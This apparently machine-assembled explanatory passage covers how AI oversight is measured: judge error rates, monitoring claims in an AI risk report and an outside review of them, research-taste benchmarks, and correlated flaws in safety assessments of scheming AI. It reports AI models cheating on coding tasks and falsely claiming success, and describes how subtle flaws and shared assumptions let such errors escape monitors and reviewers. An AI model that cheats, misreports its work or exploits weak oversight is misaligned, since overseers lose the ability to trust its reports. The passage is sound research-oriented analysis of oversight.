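|---|---|---|
| Fresh: h = 90%, f = 10% | 1.8 | 25 |
| Tired and reluctant: h = 60%, f = 5% | 2.7 | 36 |

A tired judge raises the necessary penalty by about half, but a silent auditor raises it more than tenfold. A developer who set penalties with a wide margin could therefore tolerate some fatigue in the judge. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the auditor flags good answers more often than bad ones, the expression can become negative, and no penalty would work. They add that the judge may not be as accurate on the selected answers as in general, or may be more accurate, and that all these rates can drift.

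### How much does monitoring contribute to safety?

AI companies now make public arguments that rely partly on review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend, partly because models with such goals are unlikely to exist and partly because safeguards would probably limit the harm. The safeguards include automated monitoring of the models' actions, reviews of proposed code changes, and filters that block some actions. Anthropic rated it only "somewhat likely" that the company would avert catastrophic harm from a model that was pervasively misaligned without its knowledge.

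METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

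Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its monitoring without testing the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, that protection weakens with each more capable model, and safety depends more on whether the monitoring works. More capable models will probably also make fewer obvious mistakes, so the people monitoring them will have less to find.

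## Can the size of an overseer's error be measured?

Anthropic's case that its risk is low would be stronger if someone could measure what share of problems its reviewers miss. Every graded guarantee needs a number like this, because the theorems take the size of the overseer's error as given. Developers have to estimate it, often for questions that nobody can answer with certainty.

### Setting ε without an answer key

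Irving's protocol lets a critic overrule people on a fraction ε of questions. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can check. Wei Dai told Irving that he couldn't see how an experiment would check ε, because many of the questions developers want people to judge have no known answers.

Irving first replied that developers could compare ordinary judgments with much more expensive ones, made by teams with more expertise and time. If the two differ on 3% of questions, that is some evidence of how often the ordinary judges are wrong. Developers would also have to know which distribution of questions to sample from, which Irving admits is hard.

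For yes-or-no questions, the ordinary judges' error rate differs from their rate of disagreement with the expensive judges by at most the expensive judges' error rate. If the two groups disagree on 3% of questions and the expensive judges are wrong on 0.5%, the ordinary judges are wrong on between 2.5% and 3.5%. But with the same 3% disagreement, the expensive judges could be wrong on 5% of questions and the ordinary judges on those same questions plus another 3%, or 8% in total. Developers therefore need to know the expensive judges' error rate too, and Dai's question applies to those judges as well. More time helps with errors that come from haste, but it would not have helped physicists in 1880 to doubt the aether.

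Small values of ε also take a lot of work to confirm. To be 95% sure that two groups disagree on less than 0.1% of questions, developers need about 3,000 comparisons with no disagreements. If each comparison takes one team a week, that is nearly 60 years of work.

Irving's second reply was that developers could set ε as high as possible while keeping the system useful. A larger ε lets the critic overrule more answers, which is safer but stops more true claims from winning. Developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on, say, safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving said this "isn't amazing" but expects developers to set several safety parameters this way.

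This tuning finds the most protection the system can have while staying productive, which may be less than developers need. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, a claim supported by 66 of 99 studies loses once the critic can overrule 17 answers, so developers who need such claims to win must keep ε below 0.17%. If judges wrongly trust a method that all 66 studies use, they are wrong on at least 0.66% of the list, which is above that limit. Developers would not discover this gap through tuning, because a system in which some false claims win can look just as productive.

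### Testing judges where someone knows the answer

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of question for testing oversight. The first kind is easy for specialists and hard for everyone else, like the law and surgery questions that Recchia and colleagues used. Non-specialists judge an AI's answers, and testers check those judgments against the specialists' answers to see how often the non-specialists are wrong. The second kind comes from research projects that finished after the AI's training data ends, so the testers know results that are not in that data.

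In another proposed exercise, one team prompts an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team looks for them with AI help. The first team knows where the errors are, so it can count the ones the second team misses and record what those errors have in common.

Tests like these can measure ε well for the questions they contain, but applying the result to other questions requires assuming that ε is similar for them. When specialists supply the answer key, any mistakes they share are counted as correct answers. The test therefore misses those mistakes, which matter because specialists will have to judge an AI that knows more than they do. How often laypeople misjudge surgery questions is weak evidence of how often surgeons misjudge questions that no surgeon can settle. Tests based on finished research have a similar drawback, since problems with clear results may have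 been easier to judge from the start.

### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a judge errs in each direction, they can correct the judge's totals without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Suppose a share θ of an AI's outputs are bad. As before, h is the judge's hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, so the rate of false acceptance is 1 − h and the rate of false rejection is f. The share of all outputs that the judge flags is then

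flagged = f + (h − f)θ

which gives

θ = (flagged − f) / (h − f)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 outputs, and earlier tests showed that it flags 80% of bad outputs (h) and 5% of good ones (f). Then the share of outputs that are bad (θ) is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%. Of the 1,200 flags, about 747 are correct and 453 are false alarms, and the judge has missed about 187 bad outputs.

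The correction is very sensitive to errors in f when bad outputs are rare. If 0.1% are bad, the same judge flags 5.075% of outputs, nearly all of them good. A developer who believes f is 5% will correctly calculate that 0.1% are bad. But if f is really 4.5%, the same number of flags means that 0.76% of outputs are bad, nearly eight times as many. Measuring f with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 1,900 outputs that the developer already knows are good.

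*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) deals with the case where people can label only a few outputs and an AI judge labels many more. The method looks for the values of θ, h and f that make both sets of labels most probable. It lets h and f vary only within ranges that the human labels support, which limits how bad the judge is assumed to be.

For example, suppose people identify 20 bad outputs and the AI judge flags 16 of them. The method then keeps h between roughly 67% and 87%. If the judge flags 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 76% to 83%. These limits stop the estimates from drifting to implausible values when there are few labels, but each is a 75% interval, so it will sometimes exclude the true rate and bias the result. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in return for steadier estimates. In their tests, the method reduced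 the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Sorting outputs into groups by the judge's confidence and estimating separate rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

The method treats the human labels as the truth, so it measures how far an AI judge departs from people and can't correct for bad outputs that people overlook.

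The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on both sets of outputs. In the example with 12% flagged, suppose developers measured h at 80% and then trained the AI against the judge until h fell to 40%. If the share of bad outputs rose from 9.3% to 20%, the judge would still flag 12%, and correcting with the old rates would still give 9.3%.

### Limiting the effect of a bias

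Another approach limits how much a known bias can change a judge's scores, without measuring how accurate the scores are. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) applies this approach to AI judges, whose scores often change when only the formatting of an answer changes.

Developers first alter answers in ways that shouldn't matter and measure how far the scores typically move. They can then compress all the scores towards a central value, which makes these movements smaller, and add random noise. For a random alteration of the kind they tested, the method guarantees that

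P(the scores move by more than τ) ≤ δ

In the version used in the experiments, the typical movement must be below τ√(δ/2), which is about 0.035 when τ = 0.5 and δ = 1%. If a judge's scores typically move by 0.35, developers have to compress them to at most about a tenth of their original spread.

Compressing scores shrinks the real differences between answers by the same factor as the bias. Suppose one answer deserves a score 0.3 higher than another, but a bias adds 0.5 to the worse one. The worse answer leads by 0.2 before a tenfold compression and by 0.02 after it, so it still ranks higher. Noise may hide a lead this small, which at least makes the scores look less certain, but nobody can tell from them which answer is better.

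Feuer and colleagues tested four AI judges on a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 1%, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61–99% with the original rankings, and most exceeded 80%. These figures measure how much of each judge's ranking the adjustment preserved, not whether the ranking was correct.

The guarantee covers an unmeasured bias only if that bias has no larger an effect than the biases the developers measured. A team that tests formatting but never thinks of flattery cannot know whether this condition holds. Feuer and colleagues state that the method does not establish absolute accuracy. The guarantee also applies only to the set of answers the developers tested.

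### When experts are the only standard

Questions of research judgment may have no answer key, so the best available standard is what other experts think. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used this standard to test whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

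Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for the 65 of 353 comparisons in which the researcher reported strong confidence in the revised judgment. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher also scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the confident researcher's choice in each pair 77% of the time.

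Transcripts of the discussions help explain the disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, the two researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would carry over to new settings, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Discussion can lead two people to agree in these last two kinds of cases without showing which of them was right.

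The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the worst matched them 41% of the time. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 did only just better than chance, and none of the other models did clearly better or worse than guessing. Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

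Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

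In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that the researchers had talked to each other before giving their final answers and the models had not. One of the test's creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the models could not search the web, so both groups may have lacked the resources to form a considered opinion.

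The 77% figure measures agreement, so converting it into an error fraction requires a further assumption. If each researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability p, two researchers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Assuming researchers do better than chance, 77% agreement implies that p is about 87%. But if their errors are linked, their average accuracy could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, because two researchers who agree may both be wrong.

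When an experiment can settle a question, developers can measure a judge's error directly. The argument for a new AI's safety will also depend on questions like those in TASTE.

### Errors that reviewers are least likely to notice

AI companies hope AI agents will do much of the research needed to make later AIs safe. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents gathers evidence about the next. This evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the research.

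One reason is training on human approval. Suppose an AI's research contains 100 obvious flaws, of which reviewers catch 95%, and ten subtle ones, of which they catch 20%, so that overall they catch 97 of 110, or 88%. If training removes exactly the kinds of flaw that reviewers caught, the next batch of the same size will contain five obvious and eight subtle flaws. The research is much better, but reviewers now catch only about half of the flaws, or about six of 13. If they still assume that they catch 88%, they will conclude that about one has escaped, when nearly seven have.

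AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because people are unlikely to make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that reveals a test to the AI being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". A strong AI's research might also rest on concepts that people can't follow. Agents can produce research faster than people can read it carefully, which puts pressure on reviewers to hurry.

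Many current errors are easier to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. They worry about what happens as tasks become harder to check. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence that AI research looks better than it is. When experts compared AI-written proposals with human papers without knowing which was which, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. However, the experts noticed this weakness despite the polished presentation.

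Replacing the reviewers with AI models could introduce a steady error of its own. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions with known reviewer scores, then asked 12 leading models to judge the proposed methods. The models showed a pervasive bias towards optimism.

In most fields, later work exposes errors that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment may lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake. Baig and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for measuring research judgment directly.

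### Ten studies with one flaw

An overall assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each present evidence that a new AI is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is scheming. Ten studies then find no signs of scheming. The studies never give false alarms, but each has a one in three chance of missing a real schemer. If the studies are independent, the probability that the AI is scheming falls to 1/(1 + 3¹⁰), or about one in 59,000.

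Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that none of them can detect scheming if it is false. If the assumption is true, each study misses a schemer about 26% of the time, so its overall chance of a miss is still one in three. The table shows the probability that the AI is scheming after every study has found nothing.

| Studies | Independent | Shared assumption |
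|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

A developer who assumes that ten studies are independent underestimates the danger by a factor of more than 5,000. Each study can report its own uncertainty accurately, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

Studies can also share flaws because AI agents with the same training wrote them, or because reviewers with the same biases approved them. Comparing the studies in pairs may miss some of this dependence, since three or more studies can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. The dependence can also change suddenly. If the next AI learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time.

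Debate and similar methods don't yet solve this problem. They break a question into parts and rely on the answers being easy to recombine, but a safety assessment has to combine many linked probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which some safety engineers already use. These networks are diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on each other, and they can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

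Relying on a few key papers would leave fewer links to track, but if an AI picks the papers, the assessment depends on the AI's judgment about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an AI carry out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. Developers would score the new studies by how well another AI could use them to predict the original conclusions. People could check a small set of studies more carefully. But the score measures agreement with the original research, so the new studies could repeat a flaw shared across that research and still score well.
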